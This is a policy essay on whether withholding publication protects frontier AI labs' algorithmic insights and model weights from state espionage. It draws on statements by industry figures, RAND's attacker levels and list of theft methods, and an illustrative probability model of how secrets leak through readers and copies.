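# Does withholding publication protect AI secrets from state spies when lab security is weak?

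## What labs keep secret and who disputes its value

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train the most capable AI models. Their researchers used to publish much as academics do, but in early 2023 Google began to hold papers back until it had used the findings in its own products, according to Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. That year, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said the company had been wrong to share its research so widely.

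The motive at the time was mainly commercial. A second justification has since emerged: a rival state, nearly always China in the American debate, can read whatever a lab publishes. Critics answer that a capable intelligence service can already get into a poorly guarded lab, so withholding publication mostly keeps research from academics, safety researchers and allied countries. Defenders reply that secrecy still makes spying slower and more expensive, and puts it beyond the reach of some states. Nobody has measured the effect directly, and the two sides often misunderstand each other because they mean different things by secrecy.

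### Three acts of secrecy

A lab that people call "closed" may be doing any of three things. It may withhold publication, releasing no papers or technical detail about a method. It may withhold the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up the trained model, by keeping that file on its servers and selling customers access to the model. It may also compartmentalize its secrets internally, so that each employee sees only the part needed for the job.

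Labs combine these acts in different ways. Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models. Anthropic does not release its weights but, according to its chief executive Dario Amodei, has published all its work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complained in his essay series Situational Awareness that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances while leaving "thousands of people with access to the most important secrets".

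These three measures block different routes to a lab's secrets. Withholding publication defeats open-source intelligence, the systematic collection of material that anyone may read. Withholding weights prevents a free download. Only compartmentalization changes what a spy finds after getting in.

### Insights and weights

One kind of secret is a model's weights. Meta released Llama's weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model, and Meta cannot take it back. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could likewise run and modify it, and its developer could not take it back.

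An algorithmic insight is a technique or design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. It can be in code, in documents or in somebody's head. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organization RAND, sorts insights by the stage at which they apply: the main training run (for example, a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data), the cheaper refinement that follows, and the running of the finished model for customers.

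Their worked example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an idea that can be stated in a sentence. People compare a model's answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second rates highly. A spy who obtained the idea before publication could have improved every language model their country trained from then on, though the spy would still have had no model to run. Nobody had to steal it, because Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Amodei, published the core method in 2017.

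Stolen weights give a thief a finished capability at once, with no further research. A stolen insight carries over from one generation of models to the next, which is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. But an insight is of little use to a thief who lacks the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, which economists call absorptive capacity. Such a thief might still sell it to someone better equipped. Insights also differ in shelf life, the time before others overtake them or find them independently, which can be weeks or years.

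Model weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, so a company that releases a model's weights also gives away part of its methods. An insight's value has little to do with its size. Participants in RAND's workshop pointed out that the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

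Three estimates indicate how much such methods are worth in total. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, which they round to three. Aschenbrenner uses half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and Amodei has said that the cost of a given level of intelligence falls roughly fourfold a year. At the slowest of these rates, a tenfold saving takes about 27 months, so a lab that kept 27 months of progress entirely to itself would match a rival with ten times its computing power.

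That claim depends heavily on the word "entirely." The estimate comes from years in which labs published most of what they found. It measures how fast the field's methods improved, not how much of that improvement any one lab could have kept to itself.

### What counts as weak security

Whether a lab's security is weak depends on the attacker, since a lab may be safe from ordinary criminals but vulnerable to a foreign ministry of state security. A 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights, by Sella Nevo and colleagues, introduced a scale of attackers that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse. Its five levels of operational capacity (OC) rank single operations by their people, time and money.

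| Level | People | Time | Budget, up to | Who runs such operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
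| OC4 | About 100 people with mixed skills | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-backed groups |
| OC5 | About 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for a handful of top priorities |

The last two rows describe states. An OC4 operation uses hackers, recruiters of human sources and people who can enter buildings, backed by legal cover and intercepted communications. Such operations are still routine for the top cyber-capable nations, which can run more than 100 a year. If a single service has roughly that capacity, one attempt on each of five leading labs would use about a twentieth of it. An OC5 operation is a national project that even the strongest states reserve for a few targets.

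By this scale, a lab's security is weak against states when an ordinary OC4 operation would probably succeed. RAND pairs the attackers with five levels of protection, each meant to stop the attacker of the same number. The OC3 row also matters because it includes insiders. A senior researcher has far less money than a syndicate but may already have memorized the recipe.

### The public dispute

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the investor Marc Andreessen, Aschenbrenner and Amodei have done much to shape this argument. All four have said or implied that American AI companies would struggle to keep Chinese intelligence out, but they draw different conclusions from this.

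In July 2024, Zuckerberg published an open letter alongside the largest Llama model to date. Closing off models "will not work" and would disadvantage only America and its friends, he wrote in a passage quoted by TIME. He argued that Chinese spies are skilled and that most technology companies fall well short of the security needed to stop them from stealing advanced weights. In his view, closed models would therefore leave the leading systems in the hands of a few big companies and America's adversaries, while startups, universities and small businesses went without.

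Andrea Miotti, who directs the safety group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg had admitted how easily hostile actors could steal the technology, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". The objection has merit because even if theft is likely, it takes time and may fail, and a free download removes both obstacles. Zuckerberg also had a commercial interest in free release, since Meta wanted its models to become the industry standard.

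Zuckerberg's argument was about weights, and applying it to unpublished papers takes extra steps. One has to show that spies can collect methods as readily as they can copy a file. The case may be stronger for methods, since insights are scattered across conversations, laptops and memories. One also has to show that the thief can use what he takes, which is nearly certain with a finished model but uncertain with a training method. Methods also keep changing after a theft, so a spy who wants to stay current needs continued access. Finally, withholding papers excludes different people than withholding weights does. A small business can run a free model, but few outside the large companies have the computing power to test a frontier training method at full scale. These differences don't refute the extension to papers, but Zuckerberg did not argue for it.

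Zuckerberg has since become more cautious about open release, then partly moved back towards it. He had already said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make open release unsafe (Fortune, 2025). In a July 2025 letter on "superintelligence", his term for AI well beyond human ability, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", a line quoted in Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?*. Over the following year Meta mixed open releases with proprietary ones. In August 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta had trained them by distillation, using the answers of its larger proprietary model, Muse Spark. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced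 model on the market.

Zuckerberg's stated reasons in 2026 were the danger of concentrated power and the strength of Chinese open models. In the essay covered by Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he wrote that a policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could add significant risk to American leadership. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 letter, because if a month matters that much, a security measure that delayed Chinese spies by a month would also have some value.

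Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the usual source for the claim that China already has everything. In posts from the start of March 2024, he wrote that American labs were "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and that a spy could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops. He also called the labs "fully penetrated", with China "getting nightly downloads" of their research and code, but he introduced this as "my own assumption" and offered no evidence.

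Hetzner (2024) reports in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* that Andreessen wrote the posts during a quarrel with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company's decision to publish less. Andreessen concluded that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized", then made clear that he did not want this. He was mocking closed development by taking a comparison with the atomic bomb to a conclusion he thought absurd. The posts are therefore evidence of what an influential investor believed, or was willing to say in an argument, about lab security, but they provide very little evidence of what China has obtained.

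Andreessen's firm continues to take the same position. a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), which presents the views of Andreessen's partner, says that keeping secrets "was always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. The passage cites no theft, and an employee's nationality is not evidence of spying.

Aschenbrenner quoted Andreessen's posts at length but drew the opposite lesson. His June 2024 essay described labs with almost no background checks or internal barriers, where staff kept secrets on easily hacked commercial software and gossiped at San Francisco parties. He thought American companies would by default be years ahead in methods, an advantage equivalent to having ten to a hundred times the computing power, provided they did not leak those methods. In his view, withholding publication made this lead possible, but poor security would lose it.

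He also thought the secrets "defensible". He argued that perhaps a few dozen people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, and that a company can vet, separate and monitor that many. He cited quantitative trading firms as a precedent. People in the industry had told him that an hour's conversation could destroy a firm's edge, yet the firms keep their edge. When answering the objection that security slows research, he said that 90% of the current pace, with the results kept at home, is better than full speed with everything stolen.

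That comparison depends on its second half. If spies get only some methods, late and in fragments, the choice is much closer. Aschenbrenner himself gave a reason to expect less than total theft, since he doubted that the Chinese leadership yet took advanced AI seriously enough to order the most extreme operations. He advised labs to stay ahead of ordinary economic espionage now, then harden further with government help as the effort against them grew. He predicted that without such changes key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but a successful theft may leave no public trace, so the lack of a known leak would be little evidence against his prediction. As far as the public record shows, he has not withdrawn it.

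Amodei, who heads a company with such secrets to lose, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that he had shown an early internal document on scaling, the idea that more computation and data reliably yield better models, to only a few people. He had shown other documents to almost no one. He was limiting who could read them as well as withholding publication, and had taken some inspiration from Leo Szilard, the physicist who kept early work on nuclear chain reactions quiet. He also doubted that ordinary corporate security would hold against a determined attacker. When a target is valuable enough, he thought, someone usually steals it, and he pointed to a recent breach of US officials' email accounts through Microsoft.

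In March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He said he was sure that people were trying to steal them, and added that "they may be succeeding". He asked for more help from the US government in defending the companies. He had not reversed his view since 2023, but his expectations about who would do the defending had changed.

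The $100 million figure comes from a remark in a conversation, and the speaker gave no example. RAND's study supports the part about a few lines of code but does not estimate the value of particular insights. If the figure is roughly right, a single secret would be worth ten times the largest budget of an OC4 operation, and a state able to use it would have a strong reason to try to steal it.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about how much losing secrets matters compared with export controls on chips. Aschenbrenner called the loss of algorithmic secrets a much bigger matter than the controls, which he thought might triple the cost of computing for Chinese labs. Amodei called the controls the most important policy for American national security, arguing that at any level of know-how the side with more chips gets the better model. He ranked espionage third, after the controls and government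 testing of models. In the same conversation, he described DeepSeek as the first Chinese company able to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If he is right, Chinese labs will discover on their own some of what American labs keep secret.

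## The reasoning on both sides, with a model of readers and copies

Zuckerberg and Aschenbrenner both think Chinese intelligence could get into an American lab, so they must disagree about some other step in the reasoning. Neither set out the steps. The following is a rough reconstruction of the case against withholding publication, based on what Zuckerberg, Andreessen and their allies have said.

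1. Capable states can get into the labs.
2. Once in, they find what the labs withheld.
3. They can use what they find.
4. Law-abiding outsiders, such as academics and allied companies, cannot get it.
5. So withholding publication costs friends more than rivals.

Aschenbrenner, who wants more secrecy, joked in a footnote to Situational Awareness that the labs do not share their advances with American researchers but do share them with Chinese ones. He took this as a reason to tighten lab security, though a critic of secrecy would take it as a reason to publish.

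### Testing the critics' steps

The conclusion depends on whether capable states actually get in, and showing that they can is not enough. The South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead* quotes Zuckerberg's view that stealing a model small enough for a thumb drive is relatively easy. The newsletter ChinaTalk's introduction to an article by Pablo Chavez, a former Google Cloud policy executive, raises the question of whether AI espionage is preventable. The article compares Zuckerberg's openness with the more controlled approach of OpenAI's Sam Altman. A probability is a more useful answer than a yes or no, because the risk varies with the attacker, the lab and how hard the attacker tries.

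Aschenbrenner passed on one such estimate from an unnamed security expert. The expert thought that even after a crash programme by the companies, China could probably still steal a lab's weights if that were its top priority, and that only something like a government project would bring the chance below 10%. This is good support for the critics if they mean one state making an all-out effort, but the estimate does not cover an ordinary effort or one by a weaker state.

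A spy who breaches a lab may get only part of its know-how, which consists of thousands of methods, most of them small. One researcher's laptop gives the spy only that researcher's share. If the lab has compartmentalized its work, a recruited employee can reach one compartment and would need accomplices to reach the rest. The value of a partial theft depends on the secret. A spy gets either all of an idea that fits in a sentence or none of it, but a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a thief with two thirds of it may still have a lot of work left. Stolen methods also go out of date as the lab changes its own.

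Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish insights by how far outsiders can infer them from a finished product. Anyone who used the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could see the general idea, and competitors could start to reverse-engineer it without spying. A subtle training trick, however, may leave no visible sign. Withholding a paper hides little about an idea that is already visible in the product, so the dispute is mostly about ideas that outsiders can't infer from it.

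Whether a thief can use a stolen method depends on the thief's absorptive capacity, and the evidence on that comes from studies of how states collect foreign technology. The claim that honest outsiders cannot get the method is closer to true, with some exceptions. Researchers take what they know to new employers, and outsiders sometimes make the same discovery on their own. A lab can also brief an allied government, or give a safety researcher access under contract, without publishing. The critics' argument is strongest for academics who have no such connection to a lab.

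Suppose all four premises hold. The conclusion still needs a comparison of sizes, which a few letters make easier to see. Let F be the value that friends would get from publication, and H the harm done if a rival gets the method at once. Let P be the chance that the rival steals it anyway while it still matters. If the theft succeeds but comes late, the delay alone prevents some part of H; call that part D. Withholding publication then saves

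(1 − P) × H + P × D

and costs F. If theft is certain and immediate, P is 1 and D is 0, the saving disappears, and any benefit to friends at all is reason enough to publish. The critics' argument is valid at that extreme. Away from it, they need an estimate of F, and they would have to add up the saving over every rival, since each has its own P and its own H.

### Testing the defenders' reply

Defenders of secrecy can grant that the best spies usually succeed. Their reply also comes apart into steps.

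1. Stealing a method costs a state more than reading about it.
2. Stealing takes longer.
3. Fewer states can steal than can read.
4. Cost, delay and the number of states that obtain the method all affect how much harm follows.
5. So withholding publication can be worthwhile even if the most capable service eventually gets everything.

Few people would dispute the first three claims, but how much each one matters depends on the circumstances. Extra cost matters only if it is large for the state that has to pay it. The value of extra time depends on how long an insight stays useful. A two-month delay protects a trick almost completely if competitors will overtake it within three months, but is almost useless for one that stays valuable for five years. The number of states that get the method matters only if the additional states could use it.

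This reply fits awkwardly with the American debate, where the rival is nearly always China. If China is the only concern, keeping other states out doesn't matter, and China is well able to pay the extra cost, so the only remaining benefit is delay. A defender who relies on cost and exclusion has to care about Russia, Iran or North Korea as well, and Aschenbrenner does. He compared the problem to nuclear proliferation, pointing out that the United States works hard to keep the bomb from rogue states even though it would stay far ahead of them.

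The reply also depends on the spy facing some obstacle to getting the method. If a lab's staff talk freely at parties, stealing the method may take little more effort than reading it in a paper. If the main benefit of secrecy is delay, the reply supports postponing publication more clearly than it supports never publishing. Once a rival probably has the method, continued secrecy keeps it only from friends and weaker rivals.

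### Locks and what they protect

Readers from computer security may object that there is no security through obscurity. The idea goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century Dutch cryptographer, who held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as the assumption that the enemy knows the system. There are good reasons for this. The enemy will probably learn the design sooner or later, a design that many experts have examined is likely to have fewer hidden flaws, and a key is much easier to replace than a whole system.

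Peter Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, contrasted this slogan with the wartime warning that loose lips sink ships. In his announcement of the article on a security mailing list, *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), he called both sayings clichés and asked how disclosure could both improve and harm security. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), Swire attributed the conflict to the different assumptions of two camps, which he called open source and military. His model rates only as high or low the factors that make hiding useful, such as how much an attacker learns from each attack.

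That factor differs between a hidden program and a hidden training method. Someone attacking a program can often try thousands of times and learn a little from each failure, so its design gradually becomes known. A failed attempt on an AI lab may teach a spy a lot about the lab's security but nothing about how it trains its models, so the method stays hidden until an attempt succeeds.

The deeper difference is that Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the design of a cipher, not to the messages it protects, and an unpublished algorithmic insight is like a message. Publishing a cipher's design lets strangers find flaws, which the owner can then fix. Publishing a training method may also lead strangers to improve it, but rivals get both the method and the improvements, and the owner cannot replace the method the way one replaces a stolen key. Open research may well speed up scientific progress,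 but Kerckhoffs's principle does not support that claim.

The principle does apply to a lab's defences. A lab that was safe only because spies had not yet found out where it kept its documents would be relying on the kind of obscurity the principle warns against. Kerckhoffs's preference for keeping the secret part small also applies, because a few secrets are easier to guard closely than many. A lab does the opposite if it publishes nothing but lets a thousand employees see everything.

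### A model of readers and copies

How far backwards can be roughly calculated. Take one secret method and one state that wants it. The state can get the method by breaking into a place that holds it or through a person who knows it, and a simple formula combines these two routes:

P = 1 − (1 − s)^m × e^(−Np)

P is the chance that the state obtains the method within a year. The method is written down in m separate places, such as a code repository, a laptop or an archive of chat messages, and the state has a chance s of breaching any given one of these copies within the year. N readers know the method well enough to pass it on, and each leaks it to the state at a rate of p per year, whether through a bribe, careless talk or a new job.

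The chance that a single copy is not stolen during the year is 1 − s, so the chance that none of the m copies is stolen is (1 − s)^m. If each of N people leaks at rate p, the group averages Np leaks a year. If leaks are rare and independent of one another, the chance of none in a year is e^(−Np), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the method leaks through neither a copy nor a reader is the product of the two, so the chance that it leaks through at least one is 1 − (1 − s)^m e^(−Np).

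No one has published a measured value of s or p for an AI lab, so every input here is illustrative. This example sets s at 0.1, so that each copy has a one-in-ten chance of a breach in a year, and p at 0.005, or one leak a year for every 200 readers. It compares 1,000 readers with 50, loosely following Aschenbrenner, who wrote of thousands of people with access and a few dozen who need the details. He allowed that more people need the basic idea, so N may be large for a discovery's basic idea and small for its recipe. The example also compares 15 copies with 1.

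| Readers (N) | Copies (m) | Chance of theft in a year, s = 0.1 | Chance of theft in a year, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 15 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 30% | 61% |

With 1,000 readers, the expected number of leaks is five a year, and the chance of none is under 1%. Destroying 14 of the lab's 15 copies would barely lower P, the state's chance of getting the secret. If the lab cuts the readers to 50 but keeps all 15 copies, the copies alone give the state a 79% chance. To get P down to 30%, the lab has to cut to 50 readers and one copy. If security is weaker, the same two cuts leave P at 61% when each copy has a 50% chance of a breach (s = 0.5), and at 92% when s = 0.9. Cutting readers and copies therefore helps a lab less when its remaining copy is poorly secured.

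Publication would raise P to 100% for every state at once. Withholding publication doesn't change the lab's own N, m, s and p, so it lowers P only to the level they produce. In the loosest lab in the table, where s = 0.1, it lowers the one-year P for this state by about a tenth of a percentage point. In the tightest lab, it lowers P by 70 points, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the lab's internal practices. The lab still has to withhold publication to get any of the reduction, because it can't compartmentalize a published paper.

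Labs nonetheless have a reason to withhold papers without also limiting internal access. Swire's follow-up article, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, separates the desire for security from the desire to beat competitors in the market. Withholding papers serves both, while cutting the number of readers and copies serves mainly security and slows the work. Aschenbrenner called this a tragedy of the commons, since a 10% slowdown might hurt one lab against its competitors even if the country would benefit from every lab accepting it. A lab moved mostly by competition would publish little and keep internal access wide, which is what he said the labs were doing in 2024. This doesn't prove that competition was their motive, but withholding papers is poor evidence that a lab takes spies seriously.

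### Where the model is weakest

In the formula, each copy is stolen independently of the others, but in a real lab one stolen administrator's password may open all of them. If any break-in exposed all 15 copies, the chance of losing at least one would be 10%, not 79%, and deleting 14 of them would not reduce it. Readers are not independent either, because colleagues share habits, friends and grievances.

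Spies also choose their targets, so an average leak rate is misleading. The total risk from readers is the sum of their individual leak rates. Fifty people who each leak at 0.005 a year produce a total of about 0.25, the same as 49 very discreet people at 0.001 and one person in debt at 0.2. Removing the person in debt from the list would reduce the total far more than removing forty of the others, and he is also the one a spy would look for. Targeting matters for copies too. A lab with a single copy can spend its whole security budget guarding it, but an attacker can also concentrate on it, so s would probably change with m, in a direction that is hard to guess.

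In practice, a lab can only approximate keeping a secret in a single copy. Weights can come close, because a lab can keep them on guarded servers and no employee can memorize the file. Insights are more scattered, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues doubt that a lab could ever isolate them completely. Weights are also safer under the formula because the reader term is almost zero for something nobody can carry away in conversation. Zuckerberg's thumb drive example is therefore about copies, while the worry about methods is largely about readers.

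If several labs have found the same method, their readers and copies add up. If five labs each held the risk to 30%, the state would have an 83% chance of getting the method from at least one of them. One lab's care can do little to protect a secret that a careless competitor also holds.

### A published leak model and its corrections

The least certain input is p, and the closest published work on it concerns conspiracies. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, David Robert Grimes (2016) estimated how long a large group could keep a secret such as a faked moon landing. He took three real cases in which insiders eventually exposed wrongdoing, assumed that exposure had been at least 50% likely by the time it happened, and used this to calculate a leak rate per person per year.

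| Case | People he counted | Years to exposure | Leak rate per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00000409 |
| Tuskegee study, which left syphilis patients untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00000420 |
| FBI's faulty forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 0.000245 |

The illustrative rate of 0.005 is about 20 to 1,200 times higher than Grimes's rates, but that doesn't mean it is wrong. Grimes deliberately counted too many people, including the agency's entire staff in the PRISM case, so his rates are lower bounds. He also modelled public exposure by insiders and left out discovery by outsiders, whereas a spy needs only a private word with one employee, who may hope that nobody ever finds out. However, all three secrets in his sample came out, and Grimes acknowledged that leaving out secrets that stayed hidden might have raised his estimates.

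A reader posting as nmrqip (2016) soon challenged his equations in the journal's comment pages. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip noticed that some of the curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes had put a changing number of conspirators into an equation that is valid only for a constant number. Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that three cases, one with a rate more than 50 times the others, could not support a general value of p. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the mathematics by adding up the risk over time, and noted that his main results were unaffected because they assumed a constant number of people. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the corrected equation for a growing group.

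The correction fixes the equations but doesn't answer Robbins's objection to the data. The corrected form is also the right one for a lab, because staff numbers change. Over several years the reader term depends on reader-years, so 50 people who know a method for two years carry about the same risk as 100 who know it for one. Former employees still count, since they take the knowledge with them.

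The correction left another oddity in Grimes's formula. It uses 1 − (1 − p)^N as the yearly rate of exposure, but this is a probability, so it can't exceed 1 no matter how many people know the secret. With 1,000 readers and p = 0.005, the formula gives a 63% chance of exposure in a year, while the reader term e^(−Np) implies 99.3%. The two nearly agree for small groups and low rates.

Putting his lowest and highest rates into the model, with s still at 0.1, changes the advice it gives.

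| Readers | Copies | p = 0.005 (illustrative) | p = 0.000245 (Grimes's highest) | p = 0.00000409 (Grimes's lowest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 99.9% | 84% | 79% |
| 50 | 15 | 84% | 80% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.4% | 30% | 10% |
| 50 | 1 | 30% | 11% | 10% |

At the illustrative rate, a lab has to cut both readers and copies. At either of Grimes's rates, cutting copies provides nearly all the protection, and cutting readers adds at most 19 points. A lab that believes its staff are as discreet as his figures imply should focus on securing servers and laptops, but if it expects a foreign intelligence service to court its researchers, it should also guard against leaks by staff.

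The second expectation seems more realistic, because p depends partly on what people stand to gain or lose by leaking. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" when its members risk little and gain much by betraying it. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* applies this idea to Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency. Snowden faced severe punishment and leaked anyway, whereas an AI researcher can openly leave for a better-paid job and take the method along. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model with offers of very senior posts. This second-hand story suggests that publishing can affect p by giving recruiters a list of people to contact. Withholding the paper hides the names along with the method, though a determined intelligence service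 could probably rebuild much of the list from professional networking sites.

### Delay and the number of thieves

P is the chance of theft within a year, so it doesn't measure how early in the year a theft happens. If readers leak at a combined rate of Np a year, the average wait for the first leak is 1/(Np) years. With p at 0.005, that is about 73 days for 1,000 readers and four years for 50. Copies shorten the wait. With s at 0.1, the lab with 1,000 readers and 15 copies could expect to keep a method for about 55 days, and the lab with 50 readers and one copy for about 2.8 years.

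These delays can be roughly converted into extra computation. If methods improve so fast that the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months, a thief who always gets them 55 days late needs about 17% more computation than the lab to match it. With a delay of 2.8 years, the thief would need nearly 19 times as much, but that figure greatly overstates the benefit of secrecy because other researchers would have found many of the methods by then.

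Aschenbrenner's argument depended on the size of the lead. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making very powerful AI safe, while one or two months would mean a breakneck race with no margin. The loose lab's lead of 55 days falls in the shorter range. By his reasoning, silence alone therefore gives a defender of secrecy almost nothing, even after counting delay.

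Withholding can still help somewhat if an insight is valuable only briefly. If it is worth having for only six months, the loose lab has a 96% chance of losing it in that time, and the tight lab has a 16% chance. A lab could also base how long it withholds a paper on how soon it expects rivals to get the method. If it believed its main rival would have the method within a few months anyway, it could publish then, and the only added harm would come from states that had not yet stolen it.

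The one-rival version of the formula leaves out those other states. Suppose a lab faces five of them. One is strong, with s = 0.5 and p = 0.005. The other four are weaker, with s = 0.05 and p = 0.0005 each. Publication gives the method to all five. If the lab withholds publication but keeps 1,000 readers and 15 copies, the strong state is nearly certain to get the method within a year and each weaker state has a 72% chance, so on average about 3.9 of the five get it. With 50 readers and one copy, the strong state's chance is 61% and each weaker state's is 7%, for an average of 0.9. In this invented example, withholding publication alone keeps out about one state, nearly always a weak one. That could be worthwhile if the weak states are dangerous and able to use the method. Someone who cares only about the strongest rival gains only a short delay, and a thief who sells or shares the method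 would remove the benefit of keeping it from weak states.

### Making spies choose

A state may be able to rob any one lab with its best operations but not all of them. If ordinary OC4 operations work, a leading intelligence service can run more than 100 a year and try every lab. If only OC5 operations work, it can run just a handful, and targeting five labs could use them all up, leaving none for other targets such as a foreign military's communications. The service might instead target two labs and leave three alone. Security that stops OC4 operations can therefore protect some labs even if every OC5 operation succeeds.

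Compartmentalization can further limit what a spy learns. If a spy needs three separate pieces of a method and has a 30% chance of getting each, the chance of getting all three is about 3%. This is a best case, because it assumes that the three attempts are independent and that one or two pieces are of little use alone. Compartmentalization also makes the lab's own work harder, since AI researchers often need to combine insights from several areas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the rule that nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments as especially hard to follow in AI research.

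The rationing of OC5 operations protects a lab only if an ordinary OC4 operation would usually fail to penetrate it. Withholding publication does not make a lab that secure. It means a state has to run an operation instead of reading the papers, but the state can choose the least demanding operation that works. For a poorly guarded lab, that could be one of the hundred a leading service runs in a normal year. Rationing also depends on the state's priorities. Aschenbrenner expected AI to become the top priority of every intelligence agency within a few years, with China spending billions of dollars and using thousands of people. A state that had reached that point would use its OC5 operations on the labs first, so the limit on their number would protect other targets instead.

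## What security specialists say about spies and AI labs

The model of readers and copies depends on how often spies breach a copy and how often a person who knows a secret leaks it. Nobody has measured either rate. The nearest substitute is the judgement of people who defend companies against spies or have worked in intelligence. RAND has collected such judgements twice, for model weights in 2024 and for algorithmic insights in 2026.

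### How RAND collected the judgements

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published their study in July 2026, but most of its evidence dates from a two-day workshop that RAND held in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists took part, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time. Beforehand, they filled in worksheets rating how feasible each method of theft would be and how well each security measure would work. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature for real cases, and asked people attending the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, to look for gaps in the draft.

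The team used the ratings to calculate "gap scores", which compare how capable the specialists thought an attacker was with how strong they thought the proposed defences were. If the attacker was rated much higher, the proposed level of protection was too weak, and if the defences were rated much higher, it demanded more than the threat required. The team then adjusted the levels.

Outsiders can't check these ratings. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartments and contains no scores. They also describe the rating process inconsistently. In one chapter the specialists give yes-or-no answers, which the team converts to a five-point scale, and in another the specialists score each method from 1 to 5 themselves. Readers therefore can't tell how far the specialists agreed, or whether a narrow or a clear majority supported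 a rating of highly feasible.

The panel was also weighted toward security. It included four security engineers, four heads of security, three specialists in human intelligence and three in hardware, but only one AI researcher and one AI safety specialist. Such a group is well placed to judge how a thief would get in, but less so to judge what a stolen method is worth to the thief or how much a security measure slows research.

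For its earlier study of model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. It also defined its scores more carefully, as the likelihood that a single operation by a given class of attacker could complete one step of a theft from an average technology company with only basic security. Even so, the published scores roughly represent the middle of the experts' opinions, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, the attackers that matter most here.

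Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A count of publicly known break-ins would therefore make states look less capable than they are, so expert opinion is still useful. But the people who know about the hidden cases can't show their evidence.

### Forty-four methods of theft

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 methods in nine categories. They took 38, with some changes, from the study of weights and added six specific to insights.

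| Category | Methods | New for insights | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 3 | 0 | Making a lab's machines carry out an attacker's commands |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | 0 | Misusing passwords or keys that belong to real users |
| Undermining access control | 2 | 0 | Breaking the encryption or login system itself |
| Bypassing access control | 2 | 0 | Exploiting a badly configured system or a less guarded copy |
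| AI-specific methods | 5 | 1 | Using AI models and tools as a way in or out |
| Human intelligence | 7 | 2 | Recruiting, pressuring, planting or drawing out people |
| Access to data or networks | 9 | 2 | Watching, listening, or reaching networks from nearby |
| Physical access | 9 | 1 | Getting to devices or screens in person |
| Supply chain | 4 | 0 | Going through suppliers, equipment or outside software |

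The first four categories cover most of what people usually mean by hacking but contain only ten of the 44 methods. The counts show that there are many ways around a firewall, though they don't measure risk, because the team could have divided any category more finely.

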